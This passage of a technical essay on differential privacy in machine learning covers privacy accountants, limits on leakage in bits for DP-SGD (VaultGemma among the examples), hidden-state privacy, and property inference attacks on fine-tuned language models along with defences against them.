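Sarwate and colleagues describe three families of accountants, which differ in how much of the privacy loss distribution they keep.

A Rényi accountant tracks the Rényi divergence at a range of orders α. It adds up the steps' divergences at each order, then converts each total into an ε for the chosen δ and keeps the smallest. At α = 1, the Rényi divergence is the KL divergence, so the limit in bits is one point on the curve the accountant computes.

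Zero-concentrated differential privacy gives too loose a bound here because it loses the benefit of sampling. Its single parameter ρ has to satisfy D_α ≤ ρα at every order α, and sampling barely helps at very high orders. The divergence at those orders depends almost entirely on the most extreme outputs, which come mainly from steps that included the record. The smallest valid ρ per step is therefore 1/(2σ²), the same as without sampling, and the bound for the example run would again be 5,000 nats.

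Privacy loss distribution accountants track the full distribution of one step's loss and combine the steps numerically, usually with a fast Fourier transform. They need a dominating pair, which is a pair of distributions at least as easy to tell apart as any pair of neighbouring outputs. The two distributions in Bourne and Allison's formula are a standard choice, and the mean of the resulting loss distribution is the formula's limit on the leakage. A trainer who already uses such an accountant for ε can get this limit in bits from the same calculation.

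Central limit accountants track only μ. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019) introduced this approximation for DP-SGD, and it becomes nearly exact as the number of steps grows. It is quick to compute, but it can badly understate ε when the run is still far from the Gaussian limit.

In Bourne and Allison's results, the same ε corresponds to different numbers of bits under different training schedules. On CIFAR-10, with 4,400 steps at a sampling rate of 0.0227, ε = 1 corresponds to 0.05 bits, ε = 8 to 1.8 bits and ε = 64 to 33 bits. On ImageNette, with 1,000 steps at a sampling rate of 0.1, ε = 8 corresponds to 2.1 bits. Part of the difference comes from δ, which they set according to the size of each training set.

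### VaultGemma

VaultGemma is a one-billion-parameter language model that Google trained from scratch with DP-SGD. In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) publish most of the schedule: 100,000 steps, an expected batch of 517,989 sequences of 1,024 tokens, and a noise multiplier of 0.614. Their privacy loss distribution accountant gives ε ≤ 2.0 at δ = 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for one sequence.

The paper does not state the sampling rate q, but the dataset contains 13 trillion tokens, or about 12.7 billion sequences. That implies q ≈ 4.1 × 10⁻⁵, so a typical sequence enters about four of the 100,000 batches. The small-q formula then gives a leakage of 0.0011 nats, or 0.0016 bits, per sequence. This estimate is sensitive to the number of sequences. Trainers often set δ near one over the number of records, and here δ is one over 9.1 billion. If there were 9.1 billion sequences after sampling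 and packing, the leakage would be 0.003 bits per sequence. Both figures ignore the small effect of truncating oversized batches.

Almost all of this protection comes from hiding which batches contained a sequence. The noise is so weak that, if those batches were known, one participation could reveal 1.9 bits. Four could reveal 7.6 bits, almost 5,000 times the limit when the batches are hidden.

The gap between ε and the calculated leakage is even larger than in the example run. A pure guarantee of ε = 2 would allow 2.2 bits, more than a thousand times the calculated leakage. The central limit formula fails here as well, giving μ ≈ 0.05 and an ε of about 0.3, far below the reported 2.0. In nearly every run the observer learns next to nothing about a given sequence. In one run in billions, however, the noise in one of the sequence's four batches lines up so closely with the sequence's gradient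 that the observer gets strong evidence. Because δ is only about 10⁻¹⁰, ε has to cover such runs, but they hardly affect the average leakage.

The protected unit is a sequence after sampling and packing, and Sinha and colleagues treat repeated sequences as separate units. Their sampling can include one document up to seven times, although documents from most sources appear fewer than three times. If one document produced seven identical sequences, a batch would be seven times as likely to contain one of them. The leakage grows with the square of that probability, so the limit for the shared content would be 49 times as high, or about 0.08 bits.

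## From the model's weights to what an attacker sees

The accountant's limit of 1.2 bits for the running example applies to an observer who sees the weights after each of the 10,000 steps and wants to learn anything about a record. Most attackers see less, and many want a single fact, such as whether a patient has a particular condition.

Let A be that fact, Xᵢ the patient's record, Y₁ to Y_T the weights after each step, and Z whatever the attacker sees, such as a chatbot's answers. For someone who knows all the other records, these form a Markov chain, in which each quantity depends on the earlier ones only through its immediate predecessor:

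$$A \to X_i \to (Y_1,\dots,Y_T) \to Y_T \to Z.$$

Applying the data processing inequality along the chain gives

$$I(A;Z\mid X_{-i}) \le I(A;Y_T\mid X_{-i}) \le I(X_i;Y_1,\dots,Y_T\mid X_{-i}) \le 1.2 \text{ bits}.$$

The record need not contain A. *Lower Bounds on the MMSE of Adversarially Inferring Sensitive Features* (Welfert, Stromberg and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company that releases noisy biomarkers while trying to hide a genetic predisposition correlated with them. The predisposition affects the release only through the biomarkers, so the chain still holds.

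Researchers who audit private training name attackers by their position on this chain. According to *Beyond Membership* (2025), a white-box attacker sees the intermediate models, a hidden-state attacker sees only the final model, and a black-box attacker sees only how the final model responds to records planted in the training data.

### What an attacker can do without learning more

The limit of 1.2 bits survives anything that uses only the released weights and material unrelated to the record:

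- **Querying.** An attacker can ask any number of questions and choose each one in the light of earlier answers.
- **Quantising.** Rounding the weights to fewer digits is a fixed function of the weights.
- **Distilling.** A second model trained on the first one's answers to public prompts depends on the record only through those answers.
- **Fine-tuning on unrelated data.** The new data count as fresh randomness, provided that they carry no information about the record beyond what the other training records already reveal. Next year's scans of the same patients would not qualify.

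Each of these may lower the leakage, but the inequality does not determine by how much, so the trainer still has to quote 1.2 bits.

The chain also covers only training records. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 Small with DP-SGD at ε of 2, 4 and 8, then recorded its internal activations on 1,500 new prompts. Matching the activations against candidate prompts identified the right one every time, at every ε. The prompts were not in the training set, so the guarantee did not apply to them.

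### A yes/no attribute needs its own calculation

A diagnosis that is either present or absent holds at most 1 bit, so a limit of 1.2 bits gives it no protection.

The limit is high because it allows for records whose gradients point in a huge number of directions. If the observer knows everything about the patient except a yes/no attribute, the patient's clipped gradient at each step, in units of C, is one of only two vectors, s₀ or s₁, and the observer can compute both. Only the component of the noisy update along the line between them matters, so a step that includes the record is a Gaussian channel with two possible inputs. Clipping keeps the inputs at most 2 apart, which they reach when both gradients have length 1 and point in opposite directions.

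For the whole run, the calculation has to include sampling. Let L₀ and L₁ be the factors by which each gradient raises the probability density of an output compared with pure noise. By the same small-q argument as before, the KL divergence between the two possible outputs of one step is about

$$\frac{q^2}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(L_1-L_0)^2\big] = \frac{q^2}{2}\left(e^{\|s_0\|^2/\sigma^2}+e^{\|s_1\|^2/\sigma^2}-2e^{s_0\cdot s_1/\sigma^2}\right).$$

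With opposite gradients of full length, the bracket equals 4 sinh(1/σ²). Over many steps the evidence adds up to roughly one Gaussian observation with unit noise and two possible means, μ apart, where

$$\mu^2 = 4Tq^2\sinh(1/\sigma^2).$$

The capacity of this two-input channel has no closed form, but a computer can evaluate it as a one-variable integral over a standard normal variable ξ:

$$\text{capacity} = 1-\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\left(1+e^{-\mu^2/2-\mu\xi}\right)\right]\ \text{bits}.$$

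In the running example, μ is 2.17 and the capacity is 0.54 bits, or 0.53 after correcting for terms that the small-q formula omits. The run may therefore reveal about half of the information about the attribute. An attacker who starts at even odds could guess it correctly about 86 per cent of the time.

The table shows how this capacity changes with the noise, for 10,000 steps at q = 0.01.

| σ | Limit for the whole record (bits) | Capacity for a yes/no attribute (bits) |
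|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 19.5 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.21 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.204 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.029 | 0.028 |

At σ = 5 the general limit is almost as tight as the special calculation. At σ = 0.5 the attribute has practically no protection.

The same capacity limit applies when A and the record are linked only statistically, as in the biomarker example, because each value of A corresponds to a mixture of possible records. Two mixtures are no easier to tell apart than the most distinguishable pair of records in them.

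Most attributes will leak less. If changing the attribute moves a full-length gradient by a fifth of the clipping norm, the capacity at σ = 1 falls to about 0.02 bits. This is an estimate rather than a guarantee, because training could reach weights where the two gradients are further apart.

### What breaks the chain

Each arrow in the chain is valid only if the record has no other route to the attacker. An accountant's calculation would not reveal another route, because its only inputs are q, σ and the number of steps.

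Preprocessing that uses statistics computed across the training set can let one record affect many others. If a hospital subtracts the average radiograph from every image, removing one patient changes every image that the training program receives. In the running example, each of the roughly 1,000 other gradients in a batch could change by as much as 2C, so the sum could move by about 2,000C instead of the C used in the privacy accounting. The real shift would usually be tiny, but this isn't guaranteed. Removing duplicates and filtering outliers can cause the same problem. A trainer can check for it by running the preprocessing with and without one record and counting how many rows differ. If more than one does, the bound from the privacy accounting doesn't apply to the original records.

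Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) prove in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* that training with their filter keeps the guarantee of ordinary DP-SGD. A record's score depends on the other records only through the privately trained model, and they prove that neighbouring datasets are still neighbours after filtering. They warn that filters based on aggregate statistics, such as principal components, could make neighbouring datasets differ in more and more records over training.

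Settings tuned on private data can also leak information if nobody could have chosen them before seeing the data. If a trainer compares five learning rates by their noise-free loss and publishes the best one, the choice can reveal up to log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits about a single record. If the final run uses fresh noise, the chain rule adds that run's limit of 1.2 bits, so the total is at most 3.5 bits. Choosing the best of 10,000 stopping points in the same way could add 13.3 bits.

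If the hospital trains another model on the same patients a year later with the same settings, the limit for the two models together is 2.4 bits. This combined limit can't be determined from either model alone, so the hospital needs a register of everything it has released from each dataset. The most damaging case is a chatbot that the hospital fine-tunes with DP-SGD and then lets look up patient files while answering, because the files reach the attacker without any added noise.

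*Outside data correlated with the secret.* An attacker may hold other information, such as a cousin's genome in a public database. As with related records inside the training set, the noise limits only what the model adds to this information, which may already reveal the whole secret. If it does, the attacker would guess the attribute about as well from a model trained without the patient's record.

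### Strong data processing inequalities

A strong data processing inequality also limits how much of the information can survive the processing. It uses the contraction coefficient of a channel K, which is the largest fraction of a KL divergence that can survive the channel:

$$r(K) = \sup_{P\neq Q}\frac{D(PK\,\|\,QK)}{D(P\|Q)}.$$

Here PK is the distribution of the output when the input has distribution P. If U → X → Y is a Markov chain and K is the channel from X to Y, then I(U;Y) ≤ r(K)·I(U;X).

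The clerk who miscopies one test result in ten acts as a binary symmetric channel with flip probability 0.1, whose coefficient is (1 − 2 × 0.1)² = 0.64. The original results carried 0.531 bits, so the copies can carry at most 0.64 × 0.531 = 0.340 bits, and they carry 0.320.

Dobrushin's coefficient is easier to compute. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two inputs can give to the same event, and it is never smaller than r(K). For the clerk it is 0.8. *Contraction and Statistical Inference under Privacy for Uniformly Bounded Distributions* (Grosse, Saeidian and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a channel has a Dobrushin coefficient below 1, passing an already private output through it repeatedly drives the privacy parameter towards zero.

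In training, a record used at step t passes through T − t more noisy updates before anyone sees the final weights. If each update had a coefficient below 1, the influence of early records would fade. Adding Gaussian noise does not by itself bring the coefficient below 1, because two inputs that are far enough apart remain easy to distinguish. *Privacy Amplification of Iterative Algorithms via Contraction Coefficients* (2020) makes this point and shows that the coefficient drops below 1 if the algorithm projects the weights back into a bounded set after every step. For convex, smooth losses with bounded gradients and a single pass over the data, the paper derives an (ε, δ) guarantee for each record that strengthens with the number of steps after its use. The last record gains nothing, so the paper also analyses a version that stops at a random step, which gives every record the same guarantee.

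Wang, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing the Generalization Capability of SGLD Using Properties of Gaussian Channels*, state the effect directly in terms of mutual information:

$$I(Y_T;X_t) \le r^{\,T-t}\, I(Y_t;X_t), \qquad r = 1-2\bar\Phi\!\left(\frac{D+2\eta K}{2m}\right).$$

Here X_t is the record used at step t, D is the diameter of the set that contains the weights, K is the maximum gradient norm, η is the learning rate and m is the standard deviation of the noise in each weight. The result requires projection, bounded gradients and a single use of each record, but not a convex loss. If D + 2ηK = 2m, then r is 0.68, and 20 further steps cut the information to about 1/2,000 of its earlier value.

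The formula is useless for the running example's batches. The noise in the average gradient is a thousandth of the clipping norm, so the fraction inside Φ̄ is above 1,000 for any D, and the coefficient r differs from 1 by less than 10⁻²¹⁷⁰⁰⁰. The bound is weak because it covers the case where two runs start a step at opposite ends of the permitted set. Two runs that differ in one record begin at the same point and separate slowly, so analyses that track the distance between them give better bounds.

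### When the loss is convex

A linear loss, whose gradients never change, is the simplest case in which hiding the intermediate weights helps. The final weights then depend only on the sum of the noisy updates. *It's Our Loss* (Annamalai, 2024) cites a result that the record's total contribution is a random number of clipped gradients, about qT, hidden by noise with variance Tσ². In the running example at σ = 1, that is about 100 gradients hidden by noise with a standard deviation of 100. The σ/q rule underestimates what someone who sees every step can learn, but it is about right here because the observer can't pick out the few steps in which the record stood out. It gives 0.72 bits at σ = 1 and 2.9 bits at σ = 0.5.

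Altschuler and Talwar (2022), in *Privacy of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent*, cover a much wider class of losses. They assume that each record's loss is convex and smooth with gradients no longer than L, that the learning rate is small enough for the smoothness, and that the algorithm projects the weights into a convex set of diameter D. The Rényi divergence between the final weights on neighbouring datasets then stops growing after about

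$$\bar T = \frac{Dn}{L\eta}$$

steps. In expectation, one record pulls two runs apart by at most ηL/n per step, so they need about this many steps to reach opposite sides of the set. The proof treats the runs as if they were a full distance D apart at step T − T̄ and counts the leakage only from there. It then shows that the remaining noise hides the distance D. Convexity matters because a gradient step on a smooth convex loss never moves two points further apart. A matching lower bound shows that the result is tight up to a constant factor.

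Since this is a Rényi bound, it also gives a limit in bits. But it wouldn't help the running example even if the loss were convex. The matching bound assumes that D is not much smaller than the longest gradient step, ηL, so the threshold T̄ is at least roughly n, which is 100,000 steps or 1,000 passes over the data. The example stops after 10,000 steps. Strongly convex losses, which curve upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere, are more favourable. The threshold then grows with the logarithm of n and with the condition number, the ratio of the steepest curvature to the shallowest.

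Watkins and Arora (2026), in *Differential Privacy of Gradient Descent on Perturbed Objectives*, draw one Gaussian vector before training instead of adding noise at each step. They add a linear term with that vector to the loss and run ordinary gradient descent. As the number of steps grows, the privacy guarantee for the final weights approaches the guarantee for the exact minimum. It covers regularised models such as logistic regression, and requires strong convexity and a second derivative that changes smoothly. Because it is an (ε, δ) guarantee, by itself it limits the bits revealed about a yes/no secret but not about a record's full content.

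### When the loss is not convex

Neural networks have non-convex losses, and Annamalai proved that no general improvement is possible for such losses. He designed a gradient function that, at each step, reads the previous weight, calculates how strongly the latest update suggests that the target record is present, and adds the result to a running total. It stores the total in the higher digits of the weight, where noise and other gradients do not reach it. The final weight therefore contains nearly all the evidence from the run. In tests with 100 steps at q = 0.1 and 1,024 steps at q = 0.01, an attack on the final weight alone matched the theoretical ε for an observer who sees every step. Annamalai leaves open whether ordinary losses can leak this much.

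Cebere, Bellet and Papernot (2024) tested a setting closer to ordinary training in *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model*. They inserted chosen gradients into the training of image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and attacked only the final weights. When they inserted the chosen gradient at every step, the attack reached the theoretical limit, so hiding the earlier weights gave no protection. When they inserted it at every fifth or twenty-fifth step, the attack fell short of the limit.

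To test whether a better attack could close the gap, they built a loss that keeps pushing the weight further in whichever direction the first step moved it. When batches were large relative to the noise, the information from the first step remained after all 25 steps. With small batches, some of it was lost, but the leakage settled above zero. The running example, with batches of about 1,000 and σ = 1, is well inside the large-batch regime.

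Positive results also exist for non-convex losses, but they depend on keeping the weights in a bounded region. Asoodeh and Diaz (2023), in *Privacy Loss of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent Might Converge*, prove that the privacy loss of projected DP-SGD levels off without convexity or smoothness. Chien and Li (2024), in *Convergent Privacy Loss of Noisy-SGD without Convexity and Smoothness*, reach a similar conclusion for gradients that do not change too abruptly. They also point out that, without sampling, Asoodeh and Diaz's bound is no better than treating the last step's noise as the only protection.

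Chien and Li's formula shows why non-convex training gains less. Suppose one step can multiply the distance between two runs by c. The noise added k steps later counts for c⁻²ᵏ of a full step's noise, and all later steps together count for at most 1/(c² − 1) steps. With a convex loss, c is 1 and the protection grows without limit. With c = 1.1, all later steps together count for fewer than five, however many there are. Chien and Li also note that their analysis treats all the weights as one vector, which makes the smoothness constants of neural networks large. They add that it gives no improvement over ordinary accounting until training has run for some time.

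The most recent extension covers fine-tuning without gradients, which saves memory on large language models. Chien, Chen and Li (2025), in *Privacy Amplification in Differentially Private Zeroth-Order Optimization with Hidden States*, analyse an algorithm that estimates each update from how the loss changes when the weights move slightly in random directions. They prove a bound that levels off for convex losses and provide a numerical accountant for non-convex ones. Both require projecting the weights onto a ball and adding a little noise in every direction.

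None of these results lowers the 1.2 bits for a neural network trained with the running example's settings, so the trainer should quote that figure even if only the final weights are released. Hiding the intermediate steps is still sensible because it may reduce the real leakage, but it isn't always possible. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (2025) notes that federated learning discloses intermediate updates by design.

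## Properties of the whole training set

The running example's limit of 1.2 bits covers one patient's record. It gives almost no protection to a dataset-level property, a fact about all the patients together, such as the share who carry a condition. The per-record measure can't capture leakage about such a property because it assumes someone who knows every record but one, and that person can already count the carriers to within one patient.

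### A count that hides every patient and reveals the total

Suppose the hospital counts the carriers among 100,000 patients and publishes the count plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. One patient changes the count by at most 1, so ρ is 0.5 and the release reveals at most 0.72 bits about any record. A competitor wants to know whether the hospital has 10,000 carriers or 20,000. These counts are 10,000 standard deviations apart. If the competitor guesses 20,000 whenever the published figure is above 15,000, the guess is wrong only if the noise exceeds 5,000 standard deviations, which has a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁴⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰.

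Protecting individual patients takes much less noise than hiding the total. With a standard deviation of 1,000, the limit on the information released about each record is below a millionth of a bit, but the competitor is still wrong only once in 3.5 million releases. At 10,000, the competitor is wrong about 31 per cent of the time, but a count that rough is of little use to the hospital's own planners.

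### Limits for all the records together

Differential privacy does limit what an output reveals about the whole dataset, but the limits grow with the number of records n. Under ε-differential privacy, a group of k records has a guarantee of kε, and two datasets of n records differ in at most n of them. The convexity argument that limited the leakage for one record then gives, as Cuff and Yu note,

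$$I(X_1,\dots,X_n;Y) \le n\varepsilon\ \text{nats}.$$

For zCDP, Bun and Steinke prove that a guarantee of ρ for one record becomes k²ρ for a group of k records. The bound is tight for Gaussian noise, because k records can shift the answer k times as far and the divergence grows with the square of the shift. Setting k = n gives a bound of ρn² nats for the whole dataset.

If the records are independent, the limit on the mutual information between the training set and the output is only ρn nats. The chain rule splits this information into one term per record, each conditioned on the records before it. Because the records are independent, each term is at most the per-record leakage, which is at most ρ.

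| What the trainer guarantees | Any n records (nats) | Independent records (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| ε-differential privacy | nε | nε²/2 |
| ρ-zCDP | ρn² | ρn |
| Per-record leakage of at most κ nats | no limit | κn |
| (ε, δ)-differential privacy | no limit | no limit |

The entries without a limit assume that a record can take any value. Bun and Steinke cover a case between the two columns, where the data come in independent blocks, such as several radiographs from each patient. With blocks of ℓ records, the limit is ρnℓ.

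The limits can be far above what an output could carry. For the noisy count, ρn is 72,000 bits, but a single number between 0 and 100,000 with that much noise carries at most about 15 bits. For the model in the running example, the limit of 1.2 bits per record adds up to about 121,000 bits for 100,000 independent records. If the records may depend on each other in any way, the limit is 721,000 bits per batch, which adds up to 7.2 billion bits, or about 900 megabytes, over 10,000 steps.

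The share of carriers, rounded to the nearest tenth of a percentage point, can be encoded in at most 10 bits. The records are not independent for an attacker who doesn't know that share, because each carrier makes a high share more likely. If the records are independent once the share is fixed, the attacker's uncertainty about the share adds at most 10 bits to the total. No per-record limit controls how many of those bits the model reveals.

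An (ε, δ) guarantee weakens quickly as the group of records grows, and Bun and Steinke put the size at which it stops providing protection at about ln(1/δ)/ε records. In the running example, where ε is 6 and δ is 10⁻⁵, δ rises to 0.004 for a group of two and above 1 for a group of three.

### Two records without a limit

The table has no entry for dependent records when the trainer limits only the leakage about each record. Cuff and Yu show why with the algorithm that, with a small probability p, compares two records and prints their shared number if they match or reports that they differ. In their original version, the records are real numbers.

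The leakage per record is still at most p bits, however many values a record can take. But if the two records are equal, someone who knows neither sees a complete real number with probability p, and a real number can hold unlimited information. With p = 0.001, the leakage is at most 0.001 bits for each record and infinite for the pair.

This algorithm satisfies neither pure differential privacy nor zCDP with any finite parameter, because changing one record can make a possible output impossible. A limit in bits alone doesn't rule out such an algorithm. If records can take only finitely many values, Cuff and Yu derive a limit for groups of records, but it is loose. For the earlier version with 20-bit numbers and p = 0.01, their formula allows about 11 bits for the pair, while the algorithm reveals at most 0.2 bits.

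Cuff and Yu suggest that the lack of an nε-nat limit may be an advantage, because nε nats can be too little for a useful output when n is small. With 100 records and ε = 0.01, the limit would allow a release to carry at most one nat about all the records together.

### Property inference attacks on language models

Property inference attacks try to recover a property of a whole dataset from a model trained on it. For example, a competitor might use a hospital's chatbot to estimate a patient count that the hospital does not publish. In *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025) tested such attacks on three open language models, which they fine-tuned on conversations between patients and doctors from the ChatDoctor dataset. They built nine training sets of 6,500 conversations each, three with 30 per cent female patients, three with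 50 per cent and three with 70 per cent. One kind of fine-tuning trained the model to produce the whole conversation, and the other trained it to produce only the doctor's answer.

The simpler attack needs only query access to the model. The attacker prompts the model with three openings, such as a patient greeting the doctor, and collects 2,000 continuations of each. GPT-4o then labels the patient in each continuation as female, male or unclear. The estimate is the share of women among the clear cases.

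The other attack uses word frequencies. The attacker needs a similar collection of conversations and knowledge of the base model and training procedure. They train 35 or more models on data with known shares of women, then fit a predictor that estimates the share from how often telling words, such as "ovaries" or "his", appear.

The table gives the average error for Llama 3, in percentage points.

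| Model learned to produce | Attack | 30% women | 50% women | 70% women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation | Labelling | 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Whole conversation | Word counts | 2.5 | 3.3 | 5.8 |
| Doctor's answer | Labelling | 23.6 | 5.8 | 14.0 |
| Doctor's answer | Word counts | 8.3 | 7.3 | 10.7 |

When the model had learned to write whole conversations, 500 continuations were enough to bring the labelling attack's error below 2 points, but the attack did much worse when the model had learned to write only the answers. Patients mostly reveal their gender in their own messages, which the answer-only model never learned to write, so its continuations depend on what the base model learned earlier. Before fine-tuning, between 63 and 68 per cent of the patients that the three base models generated were women.

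Huang and colleagues also estimated how often three kinds of diagnosis occurred in a training set of 50,000 conversations. For Llama 3 trained on whole conversations, the labelling attack's estimate was off by 0.6 percentage points for mental disorders, whose true share was 5.1 per cent, and by 4.6 points for childbirth, whose true share was 10.6 per cent. The base model wrote about childbirth in only 0.3 per cent of its texts, and Huang and colleagues suspect that earlier safety training had suppressed the topic.

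Classifiers leak such properties too. *Dissecting Distribution Inference* (2022) measures the leak as the number of records an attacker would have to draw from the training data's distribution to guess equally well. For models that predict bone age from radiographs, the attacker tried to distinguish a training set that was half female from one with a different proportion of females. Using only the models' predictions, the attacker was right 94.5 per cent of the time on average, which is equivalent to drawing about 12 records. For models trained on Texas hospital data, the same attack revealed almost nothing in most cases. The paper finds no reliable way to predict which datasets are vulnerable.

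### Why training with differential privacy barely helps

Huang and colleagues used ordinary fine-tuning, without added noise. In the running example, the noise in any one direction is the size of a single clipped gradient, C, while the batch contributes about 1,000 gradients. If a higher share of carriers moves the average clipped gradient by 1 per cent of C in some direction, it moves the sum by 10C, which is ten times the noise, and it can do so at every step.

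*QuanText* (Wang, Lin and Fanti, 2026) gives the general reason why differential privacy can fail to hide properties of the whole training set. The added noise usually has a mean of zero, so it largely cancels when someone averages over many records. This is also how an analyst can estimate the true share of "yes" answers from randomised responses.

One study tested whether DP-SGD hides properties of a whole training set, using 600 ChatDoctor conversations and 3,000 tweets. It fine-tuned a language model on the texts with DP-SGD at ε from 1 to 4, generated synthetic texts from it, and had a language model label each one to estimate shares such as the proportion of female patients. The error of these estimates stayed low and changed little between ε = 1 and ε = 4, so a trainer who chooses a smaller ε should not expect it to hide such a share. *Dissecting Distribution Inference* also tried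 several defences that add noise during training and found them unlikely to work. *Formalizing and Estimating Distribution Inference Risks* (2021) reaches the same conclusion from the definition of differential privacy, which hides the contribution of single records but not the statistics of the population behind them.

### Hiding a property on purpose

Group privacy is the most direct remedy because it needs no new theory. To hide the difference between 10,000 and 20,000 carriers, the trainer treats 10,000 records as one. Limiting the leak about such a group to 0.72 bits in the running example would take a noise multiplier of about 10,000. The noise in every weight would then be ten times as large as the longest possible sum of gradients from a batch, and the model would learn almost nothing.

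Another approach adds less noise by scaling it to how much the released result depends on the secret. Zhang, Ohrimenko and Cummings (2021) do this in *Attribute Privacy* with the Pufferfish framework, and distinguish two kinds of secret. A hospital may want to hide the share of its own patients with a disease, even though everyone knows how common the disease is. A company may want to hide the population its customers come from, because that reveals its marketing strategy.

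For the first kind, their mechanism releases a statistic F with Gaussian noise of variance

$$\tau^2 = \left(\frac{c\,\Delta}{\varepsilon}\right)^2 - \mathrm{Var}(F\mid \text{secret}), \qquad c=\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}.$$

Here Δ is the largest change in the average of F between two values of the secret. The subtracted term is the variation that F already has from sampling patients. If the formula gives a negative number, F needs no noise.

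Suppose carriers are on average ten years older than other patients, and the hospital wants to publish its patients' average age without revealing whether 10 or 20 per cent of them are carriers. The average differs by one year between the two cases. At ε = 1 and δ = 0.001, the noise added to the average needs a standard deviation of about 3.5 years if the hospital has 100 patients and their ages have a standard deviation of 15. With 100,000 patients it needs 3.8 years, because random variation from sampling no longer hides the difference. Collecting more data therefore doesn't make the property easier to hide. It does help hide a single patient, and ordinary differential privacy would need only 0.004 years of noise for 100,000 patients, since one patient hardly moves the average.

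The guarantee depends on assumptions that a trainer may find hard to check. Records must be independent of each other, and for each value of the secret, F must be normally distributed with a variance that doesn't depend on the secret. Zhang and colleagues show that an approximately normal F weakens the guarantee by an amount that depends on the approximation error, but the analyst still has to know how F and the secret are related.

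Chen and Ohrimenko (2023), in *Protecting Global Properties of Datasets with Distribution Privacy Mechanisms*, use a more general definition with fewer assumptions. Distribution privacy replaces the two neighbouring datasets in the definition of differential privacy with two distributions, θ and θ′, from which the whole dataset could have come:

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S\mid \theta] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D)\in S\mid \theta'] + \delta.$$

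For example, θ and θ′ could be populations with 45 and 55 per cent high earners. A domain expert has to supply these distributions. Chen and Ohrimenko's main mechanism adds noise in proportion to the largest distance between the average answers under the two distributions. It assumes that changing the distribution shifts the answers without changing their spread. They also adapt a mechanism without this assumption, but the distances it needs are often impractical to compute.

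The approach was tested on US census records from 1994. Each release contained five statistics about 100 people, including their average age and the number who were female. An attacker had to tell whether 45 or 55 per cent of the group earned more than $50,000, and trained a classifier on 200 groups for which the answer was known. Without a defence, the attacker was right 75 per cent of the time. At ε = 0.1, the mechanisms reduced this to nearly 50 per cent, the rate expected from guessing.

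The noise made the statistics much less accurate. At ε = 0.2, a weaker guarantee than the one in the attack test, the combined error of the five statistics was 177 for the basic mechanism and about 7,400 for group privacy. It was 70 for a variant that uses the natural variation in the data and adds noise only in the direction in which the statistics shift with income. For scale, two of the statistics are counts that cannot exceed 100. At ε = 5 the best variant had an error of 1.2, but the protection weakened as ε rose.

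Nuradha and Goldfeld (2022), in *Pufferfish Privacy*, extend Cuff and Yu's definition to secrets of this kind. They limit the mutual information between the secret and the output, given whatever is public, and derive how much Gaussian or Laplace noise is enough to meet the limit. A hospital could then limit, in bits, what the output reveals about the share of carriers, alongside its limit per patient. For a neural network, however, the hospital would first have to work out how the weights vary with that share, which is much harder than doing so for an average age.

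### Changing the data or the outputs

A trainer can also change the share before training. Huang and colleagues suggest discarding records until the share in the training set matches a publicly known figure. To turn 20 per cent carriers into 10 per cent, a hospital with 100,000 patients would discard the records of 11,111 of its 20,000 carriers, the patients from whom a model must learn to recognise the condition. The hospital would also have to hide the size of the remaining set, because anyone who knew the method and the original number of patients could work out the original share from the fact that 88,889 records remained.

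QuanText is a method for publishing text instead of a model. It prepares alternative distributions for chosen attributes, such as topic and sentiment, and picks one at random from those closest to the real distribution. A language model then rewrites the texts to match. In experiments on tweets, the strongest setting raised the attacker's average error from about 1 percentage point to about 10, while an overall usefulness score fell from 0.85 to 0.77.

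The method guarantees a limit on the factor by which an attacker's chance of guessing the exact share can increase. With a single attribute and the strongest setting, the factor is 2. With the three attributes of the tweets, the formula gives 2¹¹, or 2,048, so an attacker who starts with one chance in 10,000 could reach about one in five. The guarantee assumes that the language model follows its rewriting instructions perfectly and that writing style does not depend on content. If style depends on content, the factor grows by an amount that Wang and colleagues say they cannot estimate.

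Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks*, defend models already in use by training them further until, for example, the share of women in their outputs matches a chosen target. This needs no access to the original data, and they report that it makes both of their earlier attacks less successful with little loss of quality. They tune the model against the labelling attack alone and argue that no single defence can be expected to make every attacker's estimate match the target. The method gives no bound on what the weights still contain, so a different attack may recover the original share.

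### Who is harmed

In *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?*, Domingo-Ferrer (2025) argues that property inference poses no substantial privacy risk to the people in the data. Learning that a face generator was trained mostly on photos of white men may embarrass its maker, but it reveals nothing about any particular man. He sees these attacks as more useful for finding biases in training data, and he warns that unnecessary defences reduce accuracy.

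The argument holds for a person who is one of many, unless the share is so extreme that membership alone reveals the diagnosis. But the examples in this literature mostly concern harm to an organisation or a group. Huang and colleagues describe a hospital that treats many patients with HIV and fears stigma, and a company whose customer-service model reveals that the company mainly serves people on low incomes. Chen and Ohrimenko point to Lebanon, which has held no census since 1932 because the balance between its religious groups is so sensitive. In each case, people or institutions can be harmed without anyone learning a single record, so a per-record limit does not address the risk.

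Domingo-Ferrer allows one exception, in federated learning. If a phone trains on its owner's health measurements, a property of that phone's dataset is a property of its owner. The trainer can bring this property under the per-record limit by treating everything on one phone as one record, as Google does for its keyboard models, where the limit is 0.31 bits per device. The limit covers only what the trainer releases after adding noise, so a server that sees a single phone's update before the noise is added can still learn the property.

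Hospitals that train a model together could also treat each hospital as one record, which would protect each one's share of carriers. With few hospitals, though, the noise is large compared with their combined update. If ten hospitals all take part in each of 100 rounds, a limit of 0.72 bits per hospital requires a noise multiplier of 10. The noise in each weight would then be as large as the largest possible combined update from all ten.

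## What a limit in bits means for an attacker's success

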